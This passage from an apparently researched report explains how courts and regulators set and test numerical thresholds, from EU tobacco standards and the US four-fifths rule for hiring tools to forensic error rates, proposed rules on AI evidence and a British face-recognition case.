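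The case went back to the Dutch tribunal for a final decision. The foundation's website, TabakNee, suggested in *So the tobacco industry can just keep on cheating?* (2026) that campaigners who had not seen the standards might have more success. This argument is unlikely to last, because it no longer applies once the EU provides free access to the standards.

The two judgments solved the problem of secrecy but did not address validity. The Court had some reason for restraint, because how strict a limit is depends on the measuring method. Ten milligrams under the Intense method is a far stricter limit than ten milligrams under the ISO method, and switching methods without changing the number would make almost every cigarette on sale illegal. Legislators could have good reasons to do that, but it would change tobacco policy as well as improve measurement. Changing the method is now up to the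 Commission and the legislators.

The case also differs from the lawnmower case because machinery law has a broad requirement behind the standard. Latvia could have accepted that the mower met the standard and still tried to prove that the blade was too close. The tobacco directive makes both the numerical limit and the ISO method compulsory, so a regulator who thinks the method is wrong has much less to appeal to.

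### Who makes the value choices

Critics object that private committees make political decisions. Berendt, Danos and colleagues argue in *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act* (2025) that writing standards involves legal and ethical choices that need public debate. Large companies can afford to send experts to years of meetings, while civil society groups often attend only as observers. Neither the European Parliament nor the member states can veto a harmonised standard. They can object after the Commission publishes the standard's reference, but the Commission decides on the objection.

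DIN replies that private organisations do the technical work, the state makes the law and nobody has to use the standards. The technical expertise matters, because few legislators could say how far a mower's blade should be from its housing, and a parliamentary vote would not make a distance of 120 mm safer. The argument that standards are voluntary is weaker. *Is it really all about the money* (Kanevskaia, Hofmann and Pflücke, 2025) traces the Court's doubts about that argument to *Fra.bo*, a 2012 case in which the Court found that a presumption of compliance could leave sellers with little practical alternative. In the lawnmower case, the General Court acknowledged that the other ways of proving compliance were more onerous. A small company without its own testing laboratory will therefore usually follow the standard.

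The defenders' best argument is that the Commission reviews each standard before publishing the reference. The Commission says it has strengthened this review since *James Elliott*, with new guidance for its officials and closer involvement in the drafting. But it says it cannot interfere with a standard's technical content if the standard follows the proper procedure and fits the law. This limit matters little when the law is fairly specific, but when the law requires only an "appropriate" level of something, standards with very different thresholds could all fit, and the Commission's review would leave the choice to the committee.

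Giving the choice to elected legislators would make it more legitimate, but not necessarily better. The EU's legislators set the cigarette emission limits themselves and named the ISO methods for measuring emissions in the directive.

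## Hiring tools and the four-fifths rule

American employment law has a well-known threshold of 80%. The agencies that chose it meant it as a rough guide, and courts often use other measures, whereas the EU's cigarette limits bind manufacturers exactly as written. The threshold matters for AI because many employers now use software to score or reject job applicants, and New York City requires some of them to publish the calculation used for the 80% rule.

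### A number for "adverse impact"

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court considered a power company that required applicants to have a high-school education or pass a general intelligence test. Black applicants met these requirements less often, and neither had much to do with performing the job well. The Court held that such requirements could be unlawful even if the company had not meant to discriminate. Lawyers call this kind of discrimination disparate impact or adverse impact. The Court did not decide how large the gap between groups had to be.

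The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures set a numerical threshold for adverse impact in 1978. Four federal agencies issued them, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. Under the four-fifths rule, which remained in the EEOC's regulations decades later (EEOC, 2024), agencies compare the share of each race, sex or ethnic group that an employer selects. They generally treat a rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. A group's rate divided by the highest group's rate is its impact ratio. If an employer hires 50% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, the impact ratio for women is 0.7, below the 0.8 threshold.

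The 80% threshold was a compromise. Dan Biddle, a consultant on hiring tests, traces it in *Adverse Impact and Test Validation* to a committee that advised California in the early 1970s, where some members wanted 70% and others 90%.

The agencies also wrote exceptions to the rule. A gap that passes the four-fifths rule may still count as adverse impact if it is "significant in both statistical and practical terms", and a gap that fails might not count "where the differences are based on small numbers and are not statistically significant". A gap is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one that large, and practically significant if it is big enough to matter.

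An example in the EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification* shows why the first exception is needed. In it, a ban on hiring people with arrest records would exclude 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of other white people. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, so their ratio is 0.94, well above the four-fifths threshold. But the ban excludes Hispanic people at two and a half times the rate, and the agencies would treat that as adverse impact. The four-fifths rule is weak at detecting such disparities when nearly everyone passes, because it compares selection rates rather than rejection rates.

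### Counting standard deviations

The year before, the Supreme Court had used a different measure, the standard deviation, in *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977). The district, outside St Louis, had hired 405 teachers in two years, 15 of them Black. If the city counted as part of the local labour market, 15.4% of qualified teachers were Black, and hiring without regard to race would have produced about 62 Black teachers. The standard deviation, which measures how far chance typically moves such a number, is √(405 × 0.154 × 0.846), or about 7, so the district was more than six standard deviations short of 62.

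The Court considered chance an implausible explanation for a gap of more than "two or three standard deviations". Chance produces a gap of at least two standard deviations, in either direction, about 5% of the time. But without the city, only 5.7% of qualified teachers were Black, so the expected number fell to 23 and the shortfall was less than two standard deviations. The result therefore depended on which labour market was used, and the statistics could not settle that choice. The justices sent the case back for a decision on it.

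*Hazelwood* was about deliberate discrimination, but lower courts also applied its test to adverse impact. In 1988 four Supreme Court justices called the four-fifths rule no more than a "rule of thumb" for courts.

The two measures conflicted in *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014). Boston's police department fired officers whose hair tested positive for cocaine. Over eight years, about 1.3% of Black officers and cadets tested positive, compared with just under 0.3% of white ones. The city pointed to the four-fifths rule. Since more than 98% of each group passed, the impact ratio was about 0.99. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for much of New England, ruled for the officers on this point because the gap was far too large to be chance. It also refused to require practical significance, which it considered too vague for a legal test. The ruling was surely right on the facts, because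 Black officers were over four times as likely to test positive and lose their jobs.

Other courts ask whether a gap matters in practice. In *Waisome v. Port Authority* (1991), the Second Circuit, which covers New York, dismissed a statistically significant gap on a written police exam. The gap would not have been statistically significant if two more Black candidates had passed. An employer can face different tests in Boston and New York under the same federal statute.

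### The same tool under two tests

Suppose a small firm uses a screening tool on 20 applicants from each of two groups, and the tool selects 12 from the first group and 9 from the second. A large firm screens 10,000 applicants from each group and selects 50% of the first and 42% of the second.

The gap in standard deviations is the difference in selection rates divided by √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)), where *p* is the selection rate for both groups combined and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the groups. For the small firm, *p* is 21 out of 40, and the result is 0.15 / 0.158, or 0.95. For the large firm, the result is 0.08 / 0.00705, or about 11.

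| | Small firm | Large firm |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rates | 60% and 45% | 50% and 42% |
| Impact ratio | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Four-fifths rule | Fail | Pass |
| Gap in standard deviations | 0.95 | About 11 |
| Statistically significant? | No | Overwhelmingly |
| 95% confidence interval for the ratio | 0.41 to 1.37 | 0.81 to 0.87 |

The small firm fails the four-fifths rule on almost no evidence. If the tool's selections were unrelated to group membership, a gap at least this large would still appear about 53% of the time, by exact calculation. If one job had gone to the second group instead of the first, the ratio would be 10/11, or 0.91, and the firm would pass.

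The large firm passes the four-fifths rule even though the 8-point gap between its selection rates is not due to chance. If the tool had selected 50% of the second group, as it did of the first, it would have selected 800 more people from that group. Whether a gap of this size is acceptable is a policy question.

Significance tests have the opposite weakness, because they combine the size of a gap with the amount of data. With about 19,000 people in each group, the difference between selection rates of 50% and 49% is significant. For a supplier whose software screens millions of applicants, nearly every difference between groups will be significant, however slight. With few applicants, a serious disparity can go undetected. If the small firm selects 12 of 20 from the first group, an exact test finds a significant gap only if the firm selects four or fewer from the second, a ratio of 0.33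 or lower.

Calling a tool biased only if it fails both tests would remove most false alarms, but it would also have cleared Boston's hair test. A better rule would be to report the confidence interval for the ratio and, when most people pass, also compare rejection rates. The guidelines allow this but do not require it.

### What an employer can say in reply

A poor ratio does not by itself make a tool unlawful. A Title VII case has three steps, which the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out:

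1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer can then show that the practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

Congress did not define the two phrases in the second step either. The 1978 guidelines fill this gap with validation, meaning evidence that the tool measures what the job needs. An employer can show that scores predict job performance, that the test samples the work itself (as a typing test does for a typist), or that it measures a trait the job depends on. Vehicle and cigarette testing raised the same question of validity, but here it is an explicit part of the legal test.

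The Boston case went through all three steps. In 2016 the First Circuit accepted that the hair test was job-related, but it sent the case back because following a positive hair test with a series of urine tests was a possible alternative. The city settled in 2023 for $2.6 million.

An employer whose AI screener fails the four-fifths test can still be sued even if its human interviewers later correct the imbalance. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state agency's written exam passed Black candidates at about 68% of the white rate, but the agency then promoted a larger share of Black candidates than of white ones. The Supreme Court held that the candidates eliminated by the exam could still sue.

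An employer also cannot discard test results simply because they show a racial disparity. New Haven, Connecticut, threw out a firefighters' promotion exam in which minority candidates had passed at about half the white rate, far below the four-fifths threshold. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that discarding the results was racial discrimination, because the exam was job-related and the city had no strong basis for expecting to lose a lawsuit over it. The Court said that employers may consider fairness to every group while designing a test. A software company can therefore look for a model with smaller racial disparities before release, but a 1991 law forbids it to set different pass marks for different races.

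### New York City's audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, applies to software that scores, classifies or recommends candidates for jobs or promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation.

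The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection defined the calculation in its rules. Auditors calculate impact ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for the two combined, so that a tool's treatment of Black women, for example, does not disappear into averages. There are two formulas:

- **Selections:** the ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often.
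- **Scores:** the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample, then the share of each group that scored above it. The ratio is a group's share divided by the highest group's share.

If 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio for women is 40/60, or 0.67. The formula for scores is flawed because few employers select at the median. If 50 men and 50 women score above it, the ratio is 1.0, but the ten highest scorers could all be men, and an employer that interviews only the top ten would see no women.

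Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. They do not have to examine age or disability, test for statistical significance or check whether the tool predicts job performance. The law also sets no minimum ratio. The department's guidance confirms that the law does not require employers to act on the results, though other discrimination laws still apply. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaching Local Law 144.

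Montana punished drivers without telling them the speed limit. New York avoided that problem by punishing employers only for a missing audit or notice, which is easy to define. The hope was that publicity would discourage bias, but that required employers to publish their audit results.

Few employers published audit reports in the first months. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices about the tools from 13. The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law by not posting a report, because the rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole basis for a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or can overrule a human conclusion. Employers judge for themselves whether their software meets that definition, and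 outsiders cannot see how they use it. The researchers called the result "null compliance" because a missing report could mean a violation, an exempt tool or no tool at all. Publishing a poor ratio might also help somebody sue, so employers have good reason to decide that the law does not apply to them.

The city could have asked employers for the missing information, but it mostly waited for complaints. The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, an audit published in December 2025, found that the department had received two complaints in two years. When auditors called the city's helpline to report problems with hiring tools, operators misrouted 75% of the test calls. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Some of those may turn out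 to be lawful, but such different results from the same evidence suggest that the duty is harder to apply than it looks.

### Washington abandons its own rule

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told the EEOC and other agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). In September 2025, the Associated Press reported that the EEOC was closing its pending disparate-impact cases. On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, declared the 1978 guidelines unconstitutional.

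The opinion mainly argues that because almost every hiring practice affects some group more than another, an employer that fears a lawsuit over statistics will be tempted to hire by race until the numbers look right. It would therefore treat disparate impact only as a way to detect likely intentional discrimination. An employer would only have to show that a practice rationally serves a valid purpose, and aptitude tests would count as job-related from the start. The lawyers also criticized the burden of validation, counting 34 "essential" items of documentation for a study of whether a test predicts performance.

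The concern about quotas is reasonable, and *Ricci*, the New Haven firefighters' case, shows that employers can be tempted. But *Ricci* already gives people a remedy when an employer yields to that temptation. The rest of the opinion is harder to reconcile with the law it interprets. In *Griggs* the company lost even though, as the opinion concedes, the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent. Congress later wrote disparate impact into Title VII and required employers to prove "business necessity", and "rational" is a very weak reading of "necessity".

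In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Charlotte Burrows argues that the old question of whether a screening device measures what the job requires suits AI well. Burrows chaired the EEOC in 2023, when it advised employers that the four-fifths rule could apply to algorithms. A presumption that tests are job-related is easier to defend for a typing test than for a model that rejects résumés for reasons the employer cannot explain.

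The agencies have since dismantled the guidelines piece by piece, though not very neatly:

- On June 24, 2026, two weeks after the opinion, the White House's regulatory office renewed its approval of the guidelines' record-keeping requirements until June 2029, according to DirectEmployers (2026).
- The government's personnel office, OPM, removed references to the guidelines from its rules on federal hiring.
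- The Labor Department's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations*, effective October 26, 2026, withdrew the version for federal contractors, which had contained the same four-fifths rule.
- The EEOC announced in July that it planned to rescind its own version. By October it had sent a proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

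None of this changes Title VII. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* points out that the opinion binds only the EEOC, and National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that private and state-law claims survive. Judges can still use the 80% figure or standard deviations as evidence. Employers are losing official guidance on which gaps an agency will ignore, and some of the predictability that a numerical threshold gave them.

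### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known private case is against Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the company in 2023 (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He alleges that the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026). One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied.

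Workday argued that it was not the employer. In 2024 federal judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, which could make a software company directly liable for its customers' screening. In 2025 she let other applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim. Workday had told the court that its software was involved in 1.1 billion rejections during the relevant period. In June 2026 the judge again refused to dismiss discrimination claims against Workday, as Sellers (2026) reported in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*.

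No court has yet decided whether the software is biased or how to measure that bias. The four-fifths rule offers little help with Mobley's age claim because the guidelines expressly exclude age and disability. The Office of Legal Counsel also left age claims out of its opinion. Under age discrimination law, employers can defend a practice by pointing to a reasonable factor other than age, and two federal appeals courts have held that rejected applicants cannot bring disparate-impact claims under it.

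If the statistical evidence goes to trial, significance tests will settle very little. With hundreds of millions of applications, even a trivial difference between age groups would count as statistically significant under *Hazelwood*. The parties would have to argue about the size of the gap and whether one algorithm or thousands of employers with different settings caused it.

### Colorado's repealed duty

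Colorado's 2024 AI Act tried to prevent discrimination before anyone had to sue. It required developers and users of high-risk systems, including hiring tools, to take "reasonable care" to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", which covered unlawful differences in treatment or impact. The Act contained no ratio or significance test. A company that followed the Act's procedures, such as risk management and yearly impact assessments, was presumed to have taken reasonable care. This resembles the European presumption of conformity, except that it depended on the company's procedures and not on any measured property of the product.

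The duty never took effect. The legislature first postponed it from February to June 2026. In April, Elon Musk's xAI sued to stop the law, and the state suspended enforcement, as Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. On May 14, Colorado repealed and replaced the Act, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). Two months later, federal officials nevertheless singled out the repealed ban in a proposal against state AI laws, which Sequeira (2026) described in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

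The replacement law applies from January 1, 2027, and drops the duty of care against algorithmic discrimination. It instead regulates the process around automated decisions, including people's access to "meaningful human review", while ordinary discrimination law still covers the outcome. The process is easier to check than an absence of bias, but a reviewer who sees one rejected applicant at a time will not notice that a tool rejects one group far more often.

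Colorado's attorney general has promised to concentrate enforcement of the new law on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected that the state had neither defined those words nor given examples.

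## "Reliable" methods in American courtrooms

If *Mobley v. Workday* goes to trial, both sides will probably call statisticians, and the judge will have to decide whether their methods are reliable enough for a jury to hear their testimony. Federal judges make the same decision about tyre engineers and fingerprint examiners. In 1993 the Supreme Court told judges what to consider, but neither the Court nor the rules of evidence set a pass mark.

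### Frye, Daubert and Rule 702

The older test comes from *Frye v. United States* (1923). James Frye, on trial for murder, wanted the jury to hear the result of an early lie detector that measured blood pressure. A federal appeals court refused because the technique had not gained "general acceptance" among specialists in its field. A judge can apply this test without understanding the science, but it excludes sound methods that specialists have not yet accepted and admits unsound ones if their practitioners all believe in them. Several states, including Washington, still use it.

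In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), two families blamed a morning-sickness drug for their children's birth defects. The Supreme Court held that the Federal Rules of Evidence had replaced the *Frye* test in federal courts, and that judges must examine an expert's method themselves. It suggested five considerations:

- whether anyone can test the method, and has done so
- whether other scientists have reviewed it and journals have published it
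- its known or potential error rate
- whether standards control how people use it
- whether specialists generally accept it

The Court called the inquiry flexible and did not say how much weight to give each consideration. This vagueness is easier to defend than the vagueness of Montana's speed law, because a party that fails the test loses a witness but does not commit an offence.

*Kumho Tire Co. v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the judge's duty to experts who rely on experience. A worn tyre had burst on a minivan, killing a passenger. The family's expert, Dennis Carlson, examined the tyre by eye and touch and blamed a defect. He reasoned that misuse leaves four kinds of sign on a tyre, and that a tyre with fewer than two of them probably had a defect. The Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude this opinion, partly because there was no evidence that other tyre experts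 used the two-sign threshold.

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now covers all expert testimony. The testimony must help the jury, rest on "sufficient facts or data", come from "reliable principles and methods" and reflect a reliable application of them to the case. Since December 2023, the rule has stated that the party calling the expert must show that the testimony "more likely than not" meets these requirements. The judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) explained that many courts had treated them as questions about the weight of the evidence, which juries decide.

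### No fixed error rate

"More likely than not" describes how confident a judge must be that a method is reliable, not how accurate the method must be. Two judges could disagree about whether a method that is wrong one time in 20 is reliable without either misreading the rule. Appeals courts often let both decisions stand, because they overturn such decisions only for an abuse of discretion.

In practice, judges ask whether anyone has measured the error rate, and they give a lot of weight to what earlier courts admitted. If they doubt a method, they may let the expert testify only in weaker terms, for example that a particular gun "cannot be excluded" as the source of a bullet. The opposing lawyer can then raise the method's weaknesses in cross-examination. This works tolerably well in a single case, but over many cases it can keep an untested method in use for decades, because each court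 relies on the one before.

Even when a court hears an error rate, the figure may be worthless. In *United States v. Baines* (2009), a former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit put the rate at one error in 11 million cases. The FBI had made about 11 million identifications in 11 years and knew of one mistake. The appeals court upheld the admission of the fingerprint evidence. But PCAST's *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016) pointed out that the calculation assumes every mistake was discovered.

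### The 2016 attempt to supply numbers

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) was a group of scientists and engineers who advised President Obama. It examined methods for matching a trace from a crime scene, such as a fingerprint or a bullet, to a source. It first asked whether each method had "foundational validity", meaning that studies had shown it to be repeatable, reproducible and accurate at measured levels "appropriate to the intended application". A separate question was whether the examiner had applied the method properly in a particular case.

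When a method depends on human judgment, PCAST accepted as proof only studies in which many examiners judge samples whose source the researchers know, and the researchers count the mistakes. Neither the examiners nor anyone they deal with may know the answers. The samples must resemble those in real cases, the researchers must fix their analysis in advance, and people with no stake in the result must run or oversee the studies. More than one group must reach similar results.

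PCAST also wanted juries to hear the upper 95% confidence limit on the false positive rate, as well as the best estimate. If a method makes no errors in 100 independent tests, that limit is 3%, because a method with a true error rate of 3% would still make no errors in 100 tests about 5% of the time. By the same calculation, it takes 59 error-free tests to show that the rate is below 5%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. Reporting the upper limit gives the defendant a margin for uncertainty, which a testing laboratory would call a guard band.

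PCAST left inconclusive results out of the error rate. In its extreme example, a method gives 990 inconclusive results and 10 false matches in 1,000 tests. If the inconclusive results counted, a witness could claim an error rate of 1%, although every definite answer was wrong.

| Study | Best estimate of false positives | Upper limit | PCAST's view of the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints, FBI | 1 in 604 | 1 in 306 | Valid |
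| Fingerprints, Miami-Dade police | 1 in 24 | 1 in 18 | Valid |
| Bullets and cartridge cases, Ames Laboratory | 1 in 66 | 1 in 46 | Not yet valid |

The FBI's figure comes from 6 false matches in 3,628 comparisons of prints from different people. The Miami-Dade researchers suspected that most of their false matches were clerical errors, but PCAST counted them because it objected to dropping them after seeing the results.

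In an appendix to the report, PCAST wrote that a reliable method's false positive rate "should certainly be less than 5 percent". This was the closest PCAST came to setting a threshold, and it did not apply the figure strictly. It accepted fingerprint analysis even though the upper limit in the Miami-Dade study was above 5%. It did not accept firearms analysis, whose upper limit was about 2%, because only one properly designed study existed. Both decisions depended on how well researchers had measured the error rate. In an addendum, PCAST (2017) wrote that the acceptable rate "depends on context".

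The same error rate could be good enough in one case and far too high in another. Examiners in the FBI study recognised 92.5% of true matches. If the false positive rate is 1 in 306, a reported match is 0.925 × 306, or about 283, times as likely when the prints have the same source as when they don't. If the other evidence gave the suspect a 50% chance of being the source, the match raises that probability to 99.6%. If the suspect was one of 100 equally likely people, the match raises it to only 283/(283 + 99), or 74%.

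### Prosecutors and judges respond

On the day the report came out, the Justice Department objected that PCAST had overlooked "numerous published research studies". According to the addendum, PCAST asked for the studies, and the department replied in December that it had none to add.

Benjamin Kaminar, writing for a Texas prosecutors' association, made a better objection. Accredited laboratories have procedures for catching an individual examiner's mistakes, and the studies tested examiners without them, so the error rate in real cases is probably lower. The FBI study supports this, since other participants who independently examined the same prints caught all six false matches. But PCAST had found that in many laboratories, the second examiner knows what the first one concluded and may be inclined to agree. Prosecutors could settle the question by testing whole laboratories with their usual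 checks in place.

Kaminar also argued that the studies measure the examiners who took part rather than the method. This is true, but when the method consists largely of an examiner's judgment, it is hard to see how else to measure it.

Courts mostly kept admitting the evidence, though some limited what experts could claim, particularly about guns. In *Abruquah v. State* (2023), Maryland's highest court held 4–3 that an examiner should not have told the jury without qualification that bullets came from the defendant's revolver. The official note to the 2023 version of Rule 702 also advises forensic experts who use subjective methods not to claim complete certainty. But *How Trial Judges Should Think About Forensic Science Evidence*, an article in the legal journal *Judicature*, argues that existing tests do not give a reliable basis for estimating the accuracy of most forensic methods American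 courts have admitted.

### DNA software

Software can remove some of the examiner's judgment, but someone still has to show that it works on the kind of sample in the case. When several people have touched an object, their DNA overlaps and parts of it may be missing. Programs such as TrueAllele and STRmix model the mixture and calculate a likelihood ratio, which compares the probability of the data if the suspect contributed with the probability of the same data if the suspect did not.

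In a murder case in upstate New York, STRmix and TrueAllele gave different results on whether the defendant's DNA was present in a sample at about 1% of the total. In August 2016 the judge excluded the software evidence because of insufficient validity testing, and the defendant was later acquitted. PCAST then met both developers. STRmix's John Buckleton agreed that programs need testing on different kinds of mixture. TrueAllele's Mark Perlin argued that the program's mathematics made a false accusation impossible. PCAST rightly rejected this, because a correct formula still gives wrong answers if its assumptions about DNA are wrong.

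PCAST considered such software validated only for mixtures of up to three people in which the suspect contributed at least 20% of the DNA. In *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), the suspect's share was 7%. A trial judge excluded the STRmix result, but the Sixth Circuit reversed, relying partly on a study in which the program ruled out 99.1% of people whose DNA was known not to be in the mixtures. The court did not say what error rate would have been too high.

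Defendants have also asked to inspect the source code. TrueAllele's maker resisted, and Perlin estimated that reading all 170,000 lines would take eight and a half years. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered access under conditions to protect trade secrets. Tests on known samples are better evidence of accuracy than reading code, but they can miss a fault that affects only unusual samples. In 2016, a defence expert examined the code of New York City's own DNA program and found that it discarded some data without telling the user.

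*State v. Puloka* (2024) concerned AI more directly. Joshua Puloka, accused of fatally shooting three people outside a bar near Seattle, claimed self-defence and offered a phone video that a videographer had sharpened with AI software. The enhanced version had about 16 times as many pixels as the original, so most of the detail was estimated by the software. The videographer did not know what data the developers had used to train it. The judge applied *Frye* and excluded the video because forensic video analysts did not generally accept the technique. The decision was quick because no one had to measure the software's error rate, but the same reasoning would exclude an accurate tool that forensic analysts had not yet adopted.

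### Proposed Rule 707

Puloka's lawyers called a witness to explain the video, but Rule 702 does not clearly apply when a party offers a computer's conclusion without an expert, for example through a police officer who ran a face recognition search but does not know how the system works. In May 2025 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted 8–1 for a new rule to close this gap, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

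The rule, as worded that June in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, covered "machine-generated evidence" that was offered without an expert and would fall under Rule 702 if a witness testified to it. The judge would have to find that the evidence met Rule 702's requirements. The rule exempted the output of "basic scientific instruments."

The public could comment from August 2025 to February 2026, and many of the comments were critical:

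- **Too broad.** The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) observed that, taken literally, "machine-generated evidence" includes a computer printout.
- **Unnecessary.** The Justice Department wrote that the rule "would serve little purpose", as reported in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. In testimony published by U.S. Courts (2026), a witness had found no case in which anyone tried to offer generative AI's conclusions without an expert. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already presenting AI evidence this way, especially in criminal cases.
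- **Too permissive.** Some feared that the rule would encourage parties to do without experts. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, answered that "the status quo already allows this."

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules redrafted the rule in May 2026. The new version covers "artificial intelligence" and would normally require an expert to explain how the system produced its result. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could rely on other proof, such as "convincing validation tests" and studies showing "a low rate of error". Under the draft note, judges would consider whether the testing resembled the case at hand and whether anyone independent of the developer had evaluated the system. The note sets no maximum error rate.

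The committee did not put this version out for comment. At that point, any form of the rule was more than three years from taking effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reported that the committee had scheduled a conference with technical experts for October 15. That autumn, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

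Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would instead extend the hearsay rule, which generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them. In an abstract included in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), Bellin points out that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. The committee doubts that hearsay law fits, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program.

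### Defending a threshold in court

Suppose a hospital buys diagnostic software under a contract that promises "reliable" results, and sues because the software missed too many tumours. The hospital's expert testifies that reliable software finds at least 95% of tumours and that this product found 91%. Under Rule 702, the judge can ask where the 95% came from. If it comes from studies of how many tumours radiologists find, the jury will probably hear the testimony. If it is only the expert's opinion, it resembles Carlson's two-sign threshold for tyres. The judge can ask the same question if the software company's expert defends a pass mark of 90%.

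The judge can also ask whether the test cases resembled the hospital's patients, who ran the test, and how uncertain the score is. That uncertainty is as relevant to an AI benchmark as to a fingerprint study. The parties could avoid much of this argument by naming a test and a threshold in the contract. An expert would then only have to show that the tester followed the agreed procedure.

Courts defer more to federal regulations. When a company challenges one, judges review the agency's own record instead of holding a *Daubert* hearing, and ask whether the agency considered the relevant evidence and gave a rational explanation for its choice. The leading case, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), arose from Standard 208, the crash-protection rule in *Chrysler*. NHTSA had dropped its requirement for automatic crash protection, and the Supreme Court overturned that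 decision because the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone. In another case that year, the Court held that judges should defer most when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to the agency's reading. But the Court acknowledged that Congress may use a word like "appropriate" to give an agency some discretion. An agency with the power to regulate diagnostic software could therefore require the software to find 95% of tumours without proving that 95% is the scientifically correct figure. The agency would need a reasoned basis for the figure, which would then be legally binding.

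A threshold that appears only in guidance lacks this protection. Congress never gave the EEOC power to issue binding rules on what counts as discrimination under Title VII, so experts in a hiring case can dispute the four-fifths rule itself. An agency that wants its threshold to hold up in litigation therefore has good reason to issue it as a regulation. Judges may still reject a test that companies cannot rely on, as the truck makers showed in *Paccar*.

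## Police face recognition and the duty to check for bias

American judges examine a method when someone offers its results in court. British police forces must consider possible discrimination before they adopt a new technology and for as long as they use it. The law that imposes this duty sets no numerical standard, but a police force lost a case in 2020 partly because it had never checked whether its face recognition software was biased.

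### Bridges v South Wales Police

South Wales Police began a trial of live face recognition in 2017. Cameras on vans and poles filmed passers-by, and software compared each face with a watchlist of 400 to 800 people, including suspects and missing people. When the software found a possible match, an officer compared the two pictures and decided whether colleagues nearby should approach the person. In 2017 and 2018 the system may have scanned around 500,000 faces, nearly all belonging to people the police were not looking for.

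Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, said that police face recognition cameras had filmed him on a Cardiff shopping street and at a defence exhibition. He lost at first but won on three of five grounds in the Court of Appeal in *R (Bridges) v The Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). The judges held that the force had left its officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras, and that its data protection assessment was deficient as a result. They also held that the force had breached the public sector equality duty.

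This duty, in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and promote equality. It grew out of a 1999 report that found institutional racism in the police investigation into the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager. A public body must consider how a policy affects different groups before adopting it and must keep doing so afterwards. If it lacks the relevant information, it must obtain it, and it cannot delegate the duty.

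South Wales Police had three answers, and the Court of Appeal rejected them all:

- **An officer checked every alert.** The judges replied that people also make mistakes, especially when they identify strangers. The check also told the force nothing about whether the software was biased.
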